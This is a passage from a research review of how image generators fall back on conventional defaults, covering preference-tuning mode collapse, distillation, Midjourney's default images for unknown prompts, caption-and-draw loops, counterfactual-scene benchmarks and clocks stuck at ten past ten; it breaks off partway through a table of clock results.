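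Typicality bias also can't explain all the sameness in language models' answers. Fortier and colleagues compared four models' answers to 100 open-ended questions at successive stages of training. The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, before the models had learned from any preferences, and the later stages made them only slightly more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data, though it also reviews evidence that preference optimisation reduces variety.

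Researchers have tested the hypothesis only indirectly for images. Even repeating the measurement with images would be difficult, because Karczewski and colleagues found that image models assign a higher likelihood to blurred photographs than to sharp ones, and few raters would call a blurred photograph more typical.

Mannering and colleagues had 47 participants rank sets of four faces, then rate each face for attractiveness, familiarity and trustworthiness. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which were roughly equal in image quality, participants gave higher rankings to the faces they found more attractive. They did so even when asked to judge image quality, although the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Faces they found more familiar did not rank significantly higher.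 A study of this size could miss a modest effect, and a face may seem familiar because it resembles an acquaintance rather than because it is typical. But the result suggests that raters may favour a conventional look because they find it attractive, not because it is familiar.

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) compares how people and automatic scorers judge pairs of pictures in which the more typical picture is wrong. One prompt asks for a bird on a rock, with a tree stump in a particular position. The correct picture shows a penguin with the stump in the right place, and the more typical one shows a robin with the stump in the wrong place. Six annotators judged which picture matched the prompt better in 900 such pairs, and automatic scorers judged the same pairs. The table shows how often the annotators and the scorers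 ranked the correct picture higher.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

Annotators mostly accepted the penguin, while two of the three reward models did worse than chance. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP with no training on human preferences, did as badly. PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, so their bias towards robins may come from CLIP rather than from raters. However, the annotators were judging accuracy, and they might have answered differently if asked which picture they liked. A direct test would be to show raters equally good pictures of a round and a star-shaped cookie for the prompt "a cookie" and ask which they preferred.

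A liking for attractive faces, by contrast, does seem to pass from raters to reward models. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time to make 16,000 pictures, then scored them with five reward models. In four of the models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, from 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, whose raters had instructions about accuracy, fidelity and harmlessness rather than taste. Neither CLIP nor the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor showed this pattern. In one example, four reward models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, higher than a deliberately unattractive one from GPT-Image-2. The older model's picture had visible flaws.

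### Preference mode collapse

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how preference tuning affects variety. The term "preference mode collapse" describes a generator converging on a narrow set of high-scoring pictures, for instance ones that all share a glossy style or are all overexposed.

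Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four aspects. The identity prompts describe people by age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. The style prompts name one of 27 art movements, the layout prompts ask for two to five of the same object, and the tonal prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation. Each aspect has its own measure:

- **Identity:** the average similarity between generated faces, so a lower score means more variety.
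- **Style:** how much of the range of styles in a collection of real paintings the output covers.
- **Layout:** how much the positions of objects differ between pictures for the same prompt.
- **Tone:** the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast over all the pictures.

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 [dev] to raise its HPSv2.1 score, using three existing methods and their own, D²-Align.

| Model | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
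|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety, with style coverage down 75% and tonal spread down 59%. When 20 evaluators picked the model that best showed the requested range of tones, they chose the untuned FLUX.1 [dev] 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time.

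Most of these prompts specify the desired result, so a model that paints every art movement in the same glossy style is overriding instructions. Only the layout measure compares pictures made from the same prompt, so only it captures a loss of variety in details the prompt leaves open. That measure fell by less, but still substantially, from 0.563 to 0.389. When the reward also included CLIP's score for how well a picture matches its prompt, Flow-GRPO regained much of its tonal spread, which rose from 0.168 to 0.316, as one would expect if the model had been ignoring the prompts.

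Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward rather than the penalty. The reward model, HPSv2.1, turns the picture and the prompt into embeddings and scores how closely they match. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an oily, over-rendered picture, bringing it closer to human judgement. Instead of searching for suitable words, they learn a vector to add to the prompt's embedding. With the generator frozen, they choose the vector that most raises the scores of the pictures it already makes. They then fix the vector and tune the generator against the altered score. They think the vector captures the reward model's built-in bias, so tuning against the altered score should push the generator less in that direction.

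Part of D²-Align's benefit in this comparison may come from stopping early. It tuned the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. SRPO, which also ran for 20 steps, kept most of the variety too. Early stopping probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, since adding the learned vector to DanceGRPO, with its other settings unchanged, also gave a better balance between quality and variety.

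### Requests for blur, darkness and anger

Guo and colleagues tested image generators on prompts for the opposite of what reward models score highly. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add two to four qualities that rating guidelines describe as bad, such as blur, poor lighting or clashing colours. Each generator then made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. A vision-language model judged which picture better fitted the altered prompt, and its judgements agreed well with people's.

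In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 [dev] tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, produced a picture from the altered prompt that fitted that prompt no better than its picture from the plain caption. Google's Nano Banana followed the altered prompt far more often. Its HPSv3 scores fell by an average of 9.4 points when the prompt asked for something unattractive, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1 [dev] and 1.1 for DanceFlux.

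Given the altered prompt and both pictures, the reward model HPSv3 scored the picture that fit the prompt higher in only 38% of cases, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1 and 85% for PickScore. BLIP, a matching network without preference training, did so in 97% of cases, so the prompts were not too complicated for a network of this kind to match.

To isolate emotion, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited only the expression. According to their conference poster, for prompts specifying anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time, while BLIP scored the angry face higher 96% of the time. The researchers also added four emotions to 30 otherwise neutral prompts and used BLIP to score how clearly each generated face showed the requested emotion.

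| Generator | Happy | Sad | Fearful | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

DanceFlux is a tuned version of FLUX.1 [dev], and the test used the same seeds for both models, so the tuning must have caused the shift from anger towards happiness.

Real photographs did no better. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. Even when the prompt asked for the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average. Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* scored 5.23, while typical polished AI pictures score between 10 and 15.

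Preference tuning doesn't always have this effect. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore followed the altered prompts about as often as the original model. FLUX.1 Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste and partly to avoid an "AI look", did better than any other FLUX model in the test. The choice of reward seems to matter more than whether a model is tuned at all.

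### The case for polish

For a prompt such as "a cat", a developer who has to choose one default should choose a polished picture, because most users prefer one. If 95% of users want a sharp picture, a sharp one is the best single guess, just as a round cookie is the best guess when someone asks for a cookie.

A developer who cares only about satisfying the largest number of users should still follow an explicit request for an unusual look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of users want a blurred picture and half of them type "blurry", while one in a thousand of the other users types it by mistake. Then 96% of the people who type "blurry" want blur. The majority's taste can justify giving a sharp picture to the other half of the users who want blur, because they didn't ask for it.

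Guo and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that a system shouldn't sacrifice users with unusual needs to please the rest. They add a practical argument, that Nano Banana and GPT-Image make both conventional and unconventional pictures well. The practical argument is more decisive here because it removes the supposed trade-off. They also worry that users will gradually adapt their taste to the polished default, which they call "reversed alignment", but their experiments don't test this.

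A high reward score also doesn't always mean that most people like a picture. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* reports that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give overly low scores to richly detailed pictures that people find beautiful. Tuning a generator heavily to raise such a score can therefore produce smooth, simplified pictures that even people who like a polished look wouldn't choose.

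### Distillation into a few steps

Running a model with too few steps produces blurry pictures, so developers train a separate fast model (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). Distribution matching distillation (DMD), a common method, uses the same subtraction as variational score distillation, with the student in place of the 3D objects. One of the two estimates in the subtraction comes from the frozen teacher, and the other comes from a second network that is continually trained on the student's pictures.

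The loss is again reverse KL, but a student model, unlike a single 3D object, could in principle reproduce the teacher's full variety. With only four steps, it may be unable to. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) explains that the student can then lower its loss by mapping different starting noises to fewer, more probable kinds of picture. Reverse KL counts only what the student generates, so if it stops generating square cookies altogether, the loss can't pull it back towards them, as *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) points out.

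A later version, DMD2, adds an adversarial loss like a GAN's, which compares the student's pictures with real ones. This gives some information about what the student is missing, but *Data-Forcing Distillation* describes the adversarial loss as unstable and only a partial remedy. Developers also used adversarial losses to train SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell], which drew the nearly identical cats in Harrington and colleagues' examples.

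Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured the loss by comparing students with their teachers. They generated ten pictures for each of 100 prompts and used DINOv3, an image-recognition network, to score how different the pictures for each prompt were. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the results were:

| Version | Network runs per picture | Variety | FID (lower is better) | HPSv2.1 score |
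|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 56 | 0.269 | 32.15 | 0.290 |
| Four-step student | 4 | 0.214 | 37.38 | 0.309 |
| Student with repaired first step | 4 | 0.294 | 33.48 | 0.305 |

The student was 20% less varied than its teacher, and with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the drop was 17%. Both students received higher preference scores than their teachers, although DMD's training loss contains no reward model. A fast model can therefore look more polished than the original without any preference tuning of its own. The variety score, like entropy, doesn't show whether the default has changed.

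To find where variety was lost, Tang and colleagues compared how strongly the teacher and student responded to different starting noises along the run. The largest drop came in the first step. When they used the teacher for that part of the run and the student for the remaining three steps, variety rose from 0.214 to 0.312, with gains for 98 of the 100 prompts. Replacing more steps added little, and the first accounted for 91% of the total gain. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) had already proposed this combination, in which the original model sets the composition and the fast one adds the details.

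It makes sense that the loss occurs in the first step, because a four-step student has to cover in that one step the part of the run where the teacher sets the layout. The student's later steps can evidently still finish varied layouts when given them. But the combined run was more varied than the teacher, so replacing the first step does more than undo the loss. The experiment therefore can't rule out some narrowing in later steps.

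ReSeed, the repair in the table's last row, needs no teacher after training. Tang and colleagues froze the student and added about 72,000 adjustable numbers, 0.004% of its size, which act only in the first step and bring its result closer to the teacher's. On a distilled FLUX.1 [dev], a similar repair raised variety by 48%, but images matched the prompt slightly less closely and preference scores fell slightly. The success of such a small change suggests that distillation had left the alternatives in the network and mainly weakened the link between the starting noise and the layout. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* supports this, since its method made pictures from the distilled FLUX.2-klein more varied without retraining.

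*sDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the distillation loss itself. It adds a term from optimal transport, which measures how far one batch of pictures would have to move to match another. If the target batch includes square cookies and the student's batch has only round ones, some of the round cookies have to move a long way, which raises the loss even though the student never drew a square one. With two to four steps on FLUX.1 [dev] and Qwen-Image, the method produced more varied pictures than DMD2 and scored higher on prompt-following tests.

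## Generic images that appear when the prompt carries little information

The prompt "tractoajrte" doesn't specify a subject, but the generator still has to return a picture. Simonen and colleagues studied how Midjourney responds to such prompts, and they use the term "default images" for pictures that look alike although their prompts have nothing in common.

A default image differs from a default attribute, which recurs within one concept, as roundness does in images of cookies. A model can have one without the other. For example, it might draw a different scene for every unknown word but still make nearly all cookies round.

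### Ten recurring images in Midjourney

Simonen and colleagues wrote 130 prompts that a user might type but that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise. They used invented names such as "Kirk Kirkson", corrupted words, web addresses, abbreviations, Finnish and Tagalog words, and "glitch tokens" (strings known to make language models behave oddly). To choose the prompts, they searched an index of 5.8 billion captioned images for terms that were absent or rare.

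The researchers generated four images per prompt with version 6.1, 520 in total. Two of the researchers sorted these by eye and identified ten recurring images. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Many of the others contain people, birds, clouds, trees and flowers, sometimes merged into strange creatures. A single prompt could produce several of the ten images, and the same image could appear for several prompts.

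All 130 prompts used the same seed. With other seeds, the same prompt gave different default images, which shared some motifs but might not look related to a viewer. This weakens the evidence that Midjourney has a small, fixed stock of fallback images. If a prompt hardly affects denoising, unrelated prompts that start from the same noise should produce similar pictures, even in a generator whose output varies widely between seeds. Guidance may not separate them either, because an unknown word may give it little difference to amplify. Midjourney's design is not public, so this explanation is an inference from how diffusion models generally work.

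The researchers also ran several small tests, again judging the results by eye:

- **Style words:** Adding "in the style of cubism" to "kinkku", Finnish for ham, changed the look of the picture but kept its motif.
- **Familiar words:** In a longer prompt that also contained familiar words, the familiar words determined the picture.
- **Combined prompts:** Two unknown prompts together still produced default images, but 20 together rarely produced any of the ten.
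- **Model versions:** Version 6.0 gave very similar images to 6.1. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones with related motifs, such as portraits merged with plants or animals.

### Default images in ordinary use

To look for default images in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected 6.3 million prompts from Midjourney's Discord channels. They kept 189,432 distinct prompts of at most 25 characters, along with the four images for each, 757,728 in total. They used a program to group images with very similar CLIP embeddings, then discard any group in which at least half of the prompts shared a word or the prompts were close in meaning.

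This left 4,715 groups with 36,243 images, about 4.8% of the total. The median group had five images, and the largest had 100. They included portraits, intricate cityscapes, people climbing endless staircases and towns on floating islands. None of the ten images from the first experiment appeared. The researchers attribute their absence to the random seeds in ordinary use, which fits the idea that shared starting noise made the earlier images so alike.

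The 4.8% figure covers only very short prompts and depends on thresholds that the researchers chose after inspecting more than 100 ways of grouping the images, so it doesn't estimate how often Midjourney users get a default image. Some groups may also contain good responses, since a portrait is a reasonable picture for any invented name. Still, most of these images came from random seeds, so their similarity is better evidence of a narrow fallback range than the fixed-seed experiment is.

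It doesn't establish mode collapse, though, because an unknown word has few or no training pictures to compare with.

In a separate test, 48 people rated their satisfaction with four pictures, each shown with a prompt. Before generating two of the pictures, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with an invented word.

| Picture | Mean satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Generated from the prompt as shown | 4.6 |
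| Invented word in place of "raven" | 4.9 |
| Invented word in place of "leaves and flowers" | 2.6 |
| Default image for an unknown prompt | 2.4 |

Participants disliked the default image, but the test used only one picture of each kind, so the image's subject or style may have affected the rating. The raven picture scored slightly higher than the one that matched its prompt, probably because it almost seemed to contain a raven. People may therefore not notice when a generator has ignored a word in the prompt.

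### Loops between an image model and a captioning model

The information in a prompt can also disappear gradually when a captioning model describes a generated picture, an image model draws a new picture from the description, and this loop repeats many times. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, built such a loop from Stable Diffusion XL and the vision-language model LLaVA. They selected 100 starting sentences to be as different as possible and ran each one for 100 rounds at each of seven settings of the captioning model's randomness, for 700 runs in total.

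One run began with a sentence about a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action. The image became people reading in a library, then a luxurious room with a red colour scheme. Across all runs, the captions quickly moved away from the starting sentences, and the amount of change per round levelled off after about 20 rounds.

A clustering program sorted the 700 final captions into 12 groups, which included lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call these results "visual elevator music" and conclude that all the runs converged on nearly identical images.

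The images shared themes, but "nearly identical" is too strong. One of the 12 groups covers domestic scenes and food, and another covers landscapes and animals. The number 12 comes from the elbow method, a rule of thumb in which a program divides the captions into more and more groups until adding another makes the groups only slightly tighter. This method produces a number for almost any collection of text. When the researchers applied it to each randomness setting separately, it gave between 14 and 20 groups, although each setting had only a seventh of the captions. Applying it to 700 ordinary captions would show whether 12 is unusually few. The headline of PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) therefore overstates the result, especially since people seldom use generators in closed loops.

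Hintze and colleagues combined four image models with four captioning models and ran each pair 40 times. The captioning model explained 13.6% of the variance in drift, the image model 0.2%, and the particular combination 0.8%. The remaining variance, about 85%, was between runs of the same pair.

Drift here means how much the caption changed from one round to the next, so these figures don't show which model moves the loop towards lighthouses. The captioning model also has a more direct influence on this measure, because it writes the captions that the researchers compared.

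Other features of the set-up may have encouraged the polished results. The captioning model was instructed to write a description of at most 50 words "in vivid, artistic terms", which favours dramatic light over small details. All four image models date from 2022 or 2023, so newer models might behave differently.

### How small errors accumulate

A loop can produce a strong default even if each round is fairly accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of square cookies become round in each round of the loop, because the caption omits their shape, while 1% of round cookies become square. The proportions stop changing when equal numbers switch in each direction. The long-run share of square cookies is therefore

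0.01 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 9%.

If every run starts with a square cookie, 18% of the cookies are still square after 20 rounds and 9% after 100. If both error rates were ten times smaller, the loop would take longer but end at the same 9%, because the final share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. So a loop can end with 91% round cookies even if its models keep a square cookie square 99% of the time in each round.

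*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) analyses feedback loops as Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. If a chain is ergodic, it settles into the same long-run distribution from any starting point. The paper compares this to *I Am Sitting in a Room* (1969), in which Alvin Lucier repeatedly replayed and re-recorded a short speech until mainly the resonant tones of the room remained.

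Some loops that feed generated images back into a model retain traces of the starting image. When Vats and colleagues repeatedly converted pictures of horses into zebras and back, with little or no randomness, different runs settled into different end states. They also repeatedly fed a diffusion model features of its own previous pictures, without retraining it. Handwritten digits remained recognisable for many rounds, but pictures based on ImageNet photographs became tangled objects with only rough traces of their original class.

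PetaPixel reports that when the researchers extended the loop in the lighthouse experiment to 1,000 rounds, most runs kept the motif they had reached by about round 100, but a few switched to another after several hundred more rounds. The starting sentence might therefore still have influenced which motif a run showed at round 100.

### Loops with other models

Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) did not find convergence in an earlier experiment, reported in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They started with 60 photographs and ran 40 rounds in which GPT-4o wrote captions and DALL-E 3 generated images from them. The captions could be several hundred words long. In one run, a photograph of a child playing with a frisbee on a beach turned into a crowd of robed figures beneath a glowing mandala.

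By the last round, only 40% of the pictures still showed the original subject. But the runs didn't settle on a stable picture or become more like each other. The measure of visual similarity could have missed shared motifs, since it gave two very similar bathrooms only 0.51 out of 1, but comparing the words in the descriptions also showed no convergence. Longer captions may explain part of the difference from the lighthouse experiment, although the models and starting points also differed.

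Conde and colleagues found that the drawing step lost slightly more than the captioning step, with an average match between picture and text of 0.40 after drawing and 0.46 after captioning. This doesn't conflict with the 13.6% and 0.2% from the lighthouse experiment, because those figures compare models rather than steps.

Shorter loops are closer to ordinary use. *Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, but for only five rounds. Even when the starting prompt contained a single object, that object disappeared or changed in 26.4% of runs. If the risk was the same in every round, that is about 6% per round.

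Zhao and colleagues then tested 400 pairs of objects, and 246 of the pairs broke up in at least one run. How similar the two objects were in meaning or appearance hardly predicted whether they would stay together. A cow and a can of cola, for example, were a stable pair. Results for the same pairs were moderately correlated across systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen (0.48 to 0.51). Common patterns in the systems' training data could explain this, but the researchers had no access to that data.

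In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used a newer version of LLaVA to describe photographs of people and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to redraw them from the descriptions. After only one round, the people tended to look younger, and in pictures selected for their emotions they also tended to look more female. The captions mostly used neutral words such as "person", so the image model had to supply age and gender. A LLaVA model also labelled the generated people, and its errors may have affected the measured shift.

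Loops that pass the picture itself back to the generator, without a caption, lose image quality rather than drift towards common subjects. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) reports that repeatedly using the model's output as a reference picture adds noise and stray lines, with severe smudging and loss of detail from the fourth generation.

### Recurring symbols for abstract words

The models had information about what "freedom" and "marriage" mean, which they lacked for "tractoajrte", but neither word specifies anything visible. In *ACVA-Bench*, the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 repeatedly used birds to depict "freedom" and rings to depict "marriage".

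The researchers measured how much this choice varied by grouping each word's three pictures by central idea and calculating the entropy. The entropy is 0 if all three pictures share an idea, 0.92 if two do, and 1.58 if all three differ. GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.52, while the most varied model, GLM-Image, averaged 1.28. Even GLM-Image's three pictures for "tradition" all shared one idea, as did its three for "good fortune".

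These symbols recur for one word rather than across unrelated prompts, so they are not default images in the Midjourney sense. But words with similar meanings can share them. Wang and colleagues showed a vision-language model pictures generated for either "oath" or "promise" and asked it which word fitted better. Across the six generators, it was right 47% of the time, which is about chance level. The pictures for both words contained handshakes, contracts and oath-taking gestures. For "marriage" and "family", the model was always right.

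A conventional symbol is often a sensible response to this test, since the task is to express the word in an image. A wedding ring makes "marriage" easier to recognise than a couple washing dishes would. The models that expressed the words best also tended to produce the least varied pictures (a correlation of −0.89 across the six models). But the correlation was only −0.29 across the 900 sets of pictures, so a clear picture doesn't have to repeat the same symbol.

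The results may not apply to a prompt such as "a married couple repairing a bicycle in a garage", which specifies the people, the activity and the place. In Midjourney, familiar words were enough to replace a default image. The bicycle prompt still leaves the light, the camera angle and the couple's appearance open, but the tests with unknown words and 100-round loops don't measure how often the generator would make the same choices for these details.

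## When a default overrides an explicit instruction

A generator that draws a round cookie for the prompt "a square cookie" may be overriding the prompt with its default, but other faults can produce the same picture. The model may have applied "square" to the plate instead, or it may be unable to draw a square cookie. If the prompt was instead "a cookie that exactly fills a square tin", the model may have failed to infer that the cookie must be square.

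Each explanation needs its own control. To detect misreading, a tester can pair the prompt with a matched ordinary one, such as "a square cookie on a round plate" with "a round cookie on a square plate". A model that mixes up attributes should fail at both about equally often, while a model with a strong default for round cookies should fail mainly at the square one. To rule out inability, the tester has to get the same model to produce a square cookie another way, for instance from a reference picture. To rule out weak reasoning, the tester has to describe the visible result outright in the prompt. If a default is overriding the instruction, the failed pictures should show round cookies, whereas a model that can't handle the request might draw a triangle or a lump.

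An instruction can also make the requested output much more likely and still fail most of the time. As a hypothetical example, suppose adding the word "square" to a prompt multiplies the odds of a square cookie by 20. If a model draws 80% round and 20% square cookies without the word, adding it raises the odds of a square cookie from 1:4 to 20:4, so 83% come out square. If the model draws 98% round and 2% square cookies, the odds rise from 1:49 to 20:49, so only 29% come out square.

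### Scenes that contradict everyday laws

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CF-World, a benchmark built around matched ordinary prompts. The title refers to a fable about a turkey that expects food whenever the farmer comes, until it is killed for Thanksgiving. CF-World has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, most of them about laws taught in middle school.

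Every scenario has three prompts. The factual prompt describes an ordinary scene, such as ice cubes in a glass of water (an invented example). The explicit counterfactual prompt states a changed law, that ice is heavier than water, and its result, that the cubes are lying on the bottom of the glass. The implicit counterfactual prompt states only the changed law, so the model must infer where the cubes go. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model that reads text and images, drafted 3,000 scenarios, and five of the researchers kept those that at least two of them approved.

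A vision-language model then scores each picture from 0 to 1 on a set of questions. The question about the key feature, in this case the position of the ice, has a weight of 12 to 16. Questions about whether the whole scene fits the law have a total weight of 7 to 9, and questions about technical quality have a total weight of 1 to 3. If a model's factual picture scores below 0.5, both of its counterfactual scores for that scenario become zero. This prevents a model that can't draw ice in a glass from getting credit for an accidental success. In a check on 150 pictures, a threshold of 0.5 best matched people's judgement of whether the main subject was recognisable.

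All 14 models scored lower on the counterfactual prompts. The table shows nine of them, with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge.

| Model | Factual | Explicit counterfactual | Implicit counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
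| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The difference in score between explicit and implicit prompts mostly reflects reasoning, because only the implicit prompt leaves out the visible result. An override could show up between factual and explicit prompts, where Nano Banana Pro's score drops by 0.17 points and Qwen-Image's by 0.42.

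Gemini-3-Pro, the first judge, also wrote the scenarios and questions and belongs to the same model family as Nano Banana Pro, so a second judge is useful. Qwen3-VL, which had stricter instructions, gave Nano Banana Pro only 0.67 on the explicit prompts, but the two judges ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order. Both had moderate to good agreement with two human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.71 overall and 0.58 on the explicit prompts for Gemini-3-Pro, and 0.76 and 0.70 for Qwen3-VL.

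Lei and colleagues also suggest that better knowledge of the ordinary world can make a counterfactual scene harder to draw, but their evidence is a single pair of models, which is weak support for a general rule. With Qwen3-VL as judge, Qwen-Image scored higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts and lower on explicit ones, on average over five sets of seeds. With Gemini-3-Pro as judge, however, FLUX.2-dev scored higher on both kinds of prompt, and the commercial models had the highest scores at every level.

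### How much of the drop is override

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Suppose 20% of a model's factual pictures score 0.2 and the rest score 0.95, for an average of 0.80. Even if the model did just as well under changed laws, the zero rule would lower its explicit average to 0.76, a small drop compared with Qwen-Image's fall to 0.38. The questions about the whole scene matter more because they make up roughly 30% to 40% of the score. A picture with the ice on the bottom can lose those points if something else in the scene still follows the ordinary law.

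Lei and colleagues ran three further tests on the ten open models, with Qwen3-VL as judge. The drop from factual to explicit prompts was between 0.39 and 0.51 for these models.

One test removed the laws and asked only for unusual combinations, using 113 pairs of things that seldom appear together from a 2024 collection called LC-Mis. Its standard example is iced cola in a teacup, which models tended to draw in a glass. Gemini-3-Pro supplied a common counterpart for each pair. The models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones, a loss of only 0.07 to 0.15.

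Another test kept the changed law but replaced the names of objects or attributes in the described result with descriptive phrases. If a name such as "ice" triggers the usual picture, avoiding the name should help. It did in all ten models, but only by 0.01 to 0.09, with the largest gain in FLUX.2-dev. Several of these gains are no bigger than the differences between runs with different seeds. The improvement across all ten models suggests a real effect, though the descriptions might also help because they are more detailed.

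The last test used abstract symbols instead of realistic scenes, with 198 prompts about 33 rules. A changed rule might make gravity pull left, for example. The models did badly even with the ordinary rules, scoring between 0.19 and 0.61. Changing the rules lowered the scores by 0.12 at most, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 either way. It is hard to observe a normal rule overriding an instruction when the model can't reliably apply the normal rule.

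Override therefore probably explains some of the drop in the open models, but there is no good estimate of how much. The rare pairs give a low figure, though their defaults may be weaker than the expectation that ice floats. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules is the main bottleneck, which fits the symbol test better than it fits the explicit prompts, because those already describe the result. Testing a version of the explicit prompt that describes the result without mentioning any law, and counting how many failed pictures show the ordinary outcome, would help to settle the matter. The question remains open for commercial models because the three tests did not include them.

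### Clocks at ten past ten

Clocks allow such a count because the hands show whether the model followed the prompt and, if not, whether it fell back on the default. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* points out that most analogue watches in an image search show ten past ten. Advertisers have long preferred to show watches at that time.

In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) asked four open models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, and FLUX.1) for clocks in 20 styles showing 48 different times. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested position. According to the automatic clock readers, the hands were off by about 90 degrees on average, which is what random positions would give.

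In a separate analysis that varied the requested time, ten past ten appeared on 34% of readable clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 26% from FLUX.1, 48% from the newer FLUX.2 and 47% from Google's Nano Banana. Most of the wrong clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, however, showed a time other than ten past ten.

Güzelant and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on about 10,000 clock pictures that did not favour ten past ten. Instead of a time in words, they gave it the angles of the hands as numbers, converted into embeddings. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on the reader. It stayed below 1% for a copy trained with times in words, and for the original model when the prompt described where each hand should point. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main obstacle was apparently the link between words and angles. When the model can't translate a time into angles,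 it falls back on the default, much as it does with an unknown word.

Some newer models do make that link. In October 2026, Cazzaniga tested 52 models on a commercial platform (*It's Always 10:10*, 2026). Each picture was supposed to contain three clocks, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models received the request in several forms. Two AI readers judged the results without knowing what had been requested, and they agreed on the category of 96% of the dials.

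| Request to the 20 current models | All three clocks correct | Single dials at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | (no target) | 74% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 25% |
| Positions of the hands in words | 30% | 22% |
| The same words plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 5% |

Requesting a time in digits reduced the odds of ten past ten by a factor of about 8.5, so the request clearly had an effect. Of the 540 dials in that condition, 309 were wrong, and 136 of those (44%) showed ten past ten. Randomly placed hands would fall in the range Cazzaniga counts as ten past ten only about 1% of the time. Even though this is one of the strongest known defaults, it accounts for a little less than half of the errors. Most of the other errors were different wrong times, and 26 dials had the hour and minute hands swapped.

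The average conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time given, of 27 | Pictures correct with digits, of 9 | Pictures correct with a drawing, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 |
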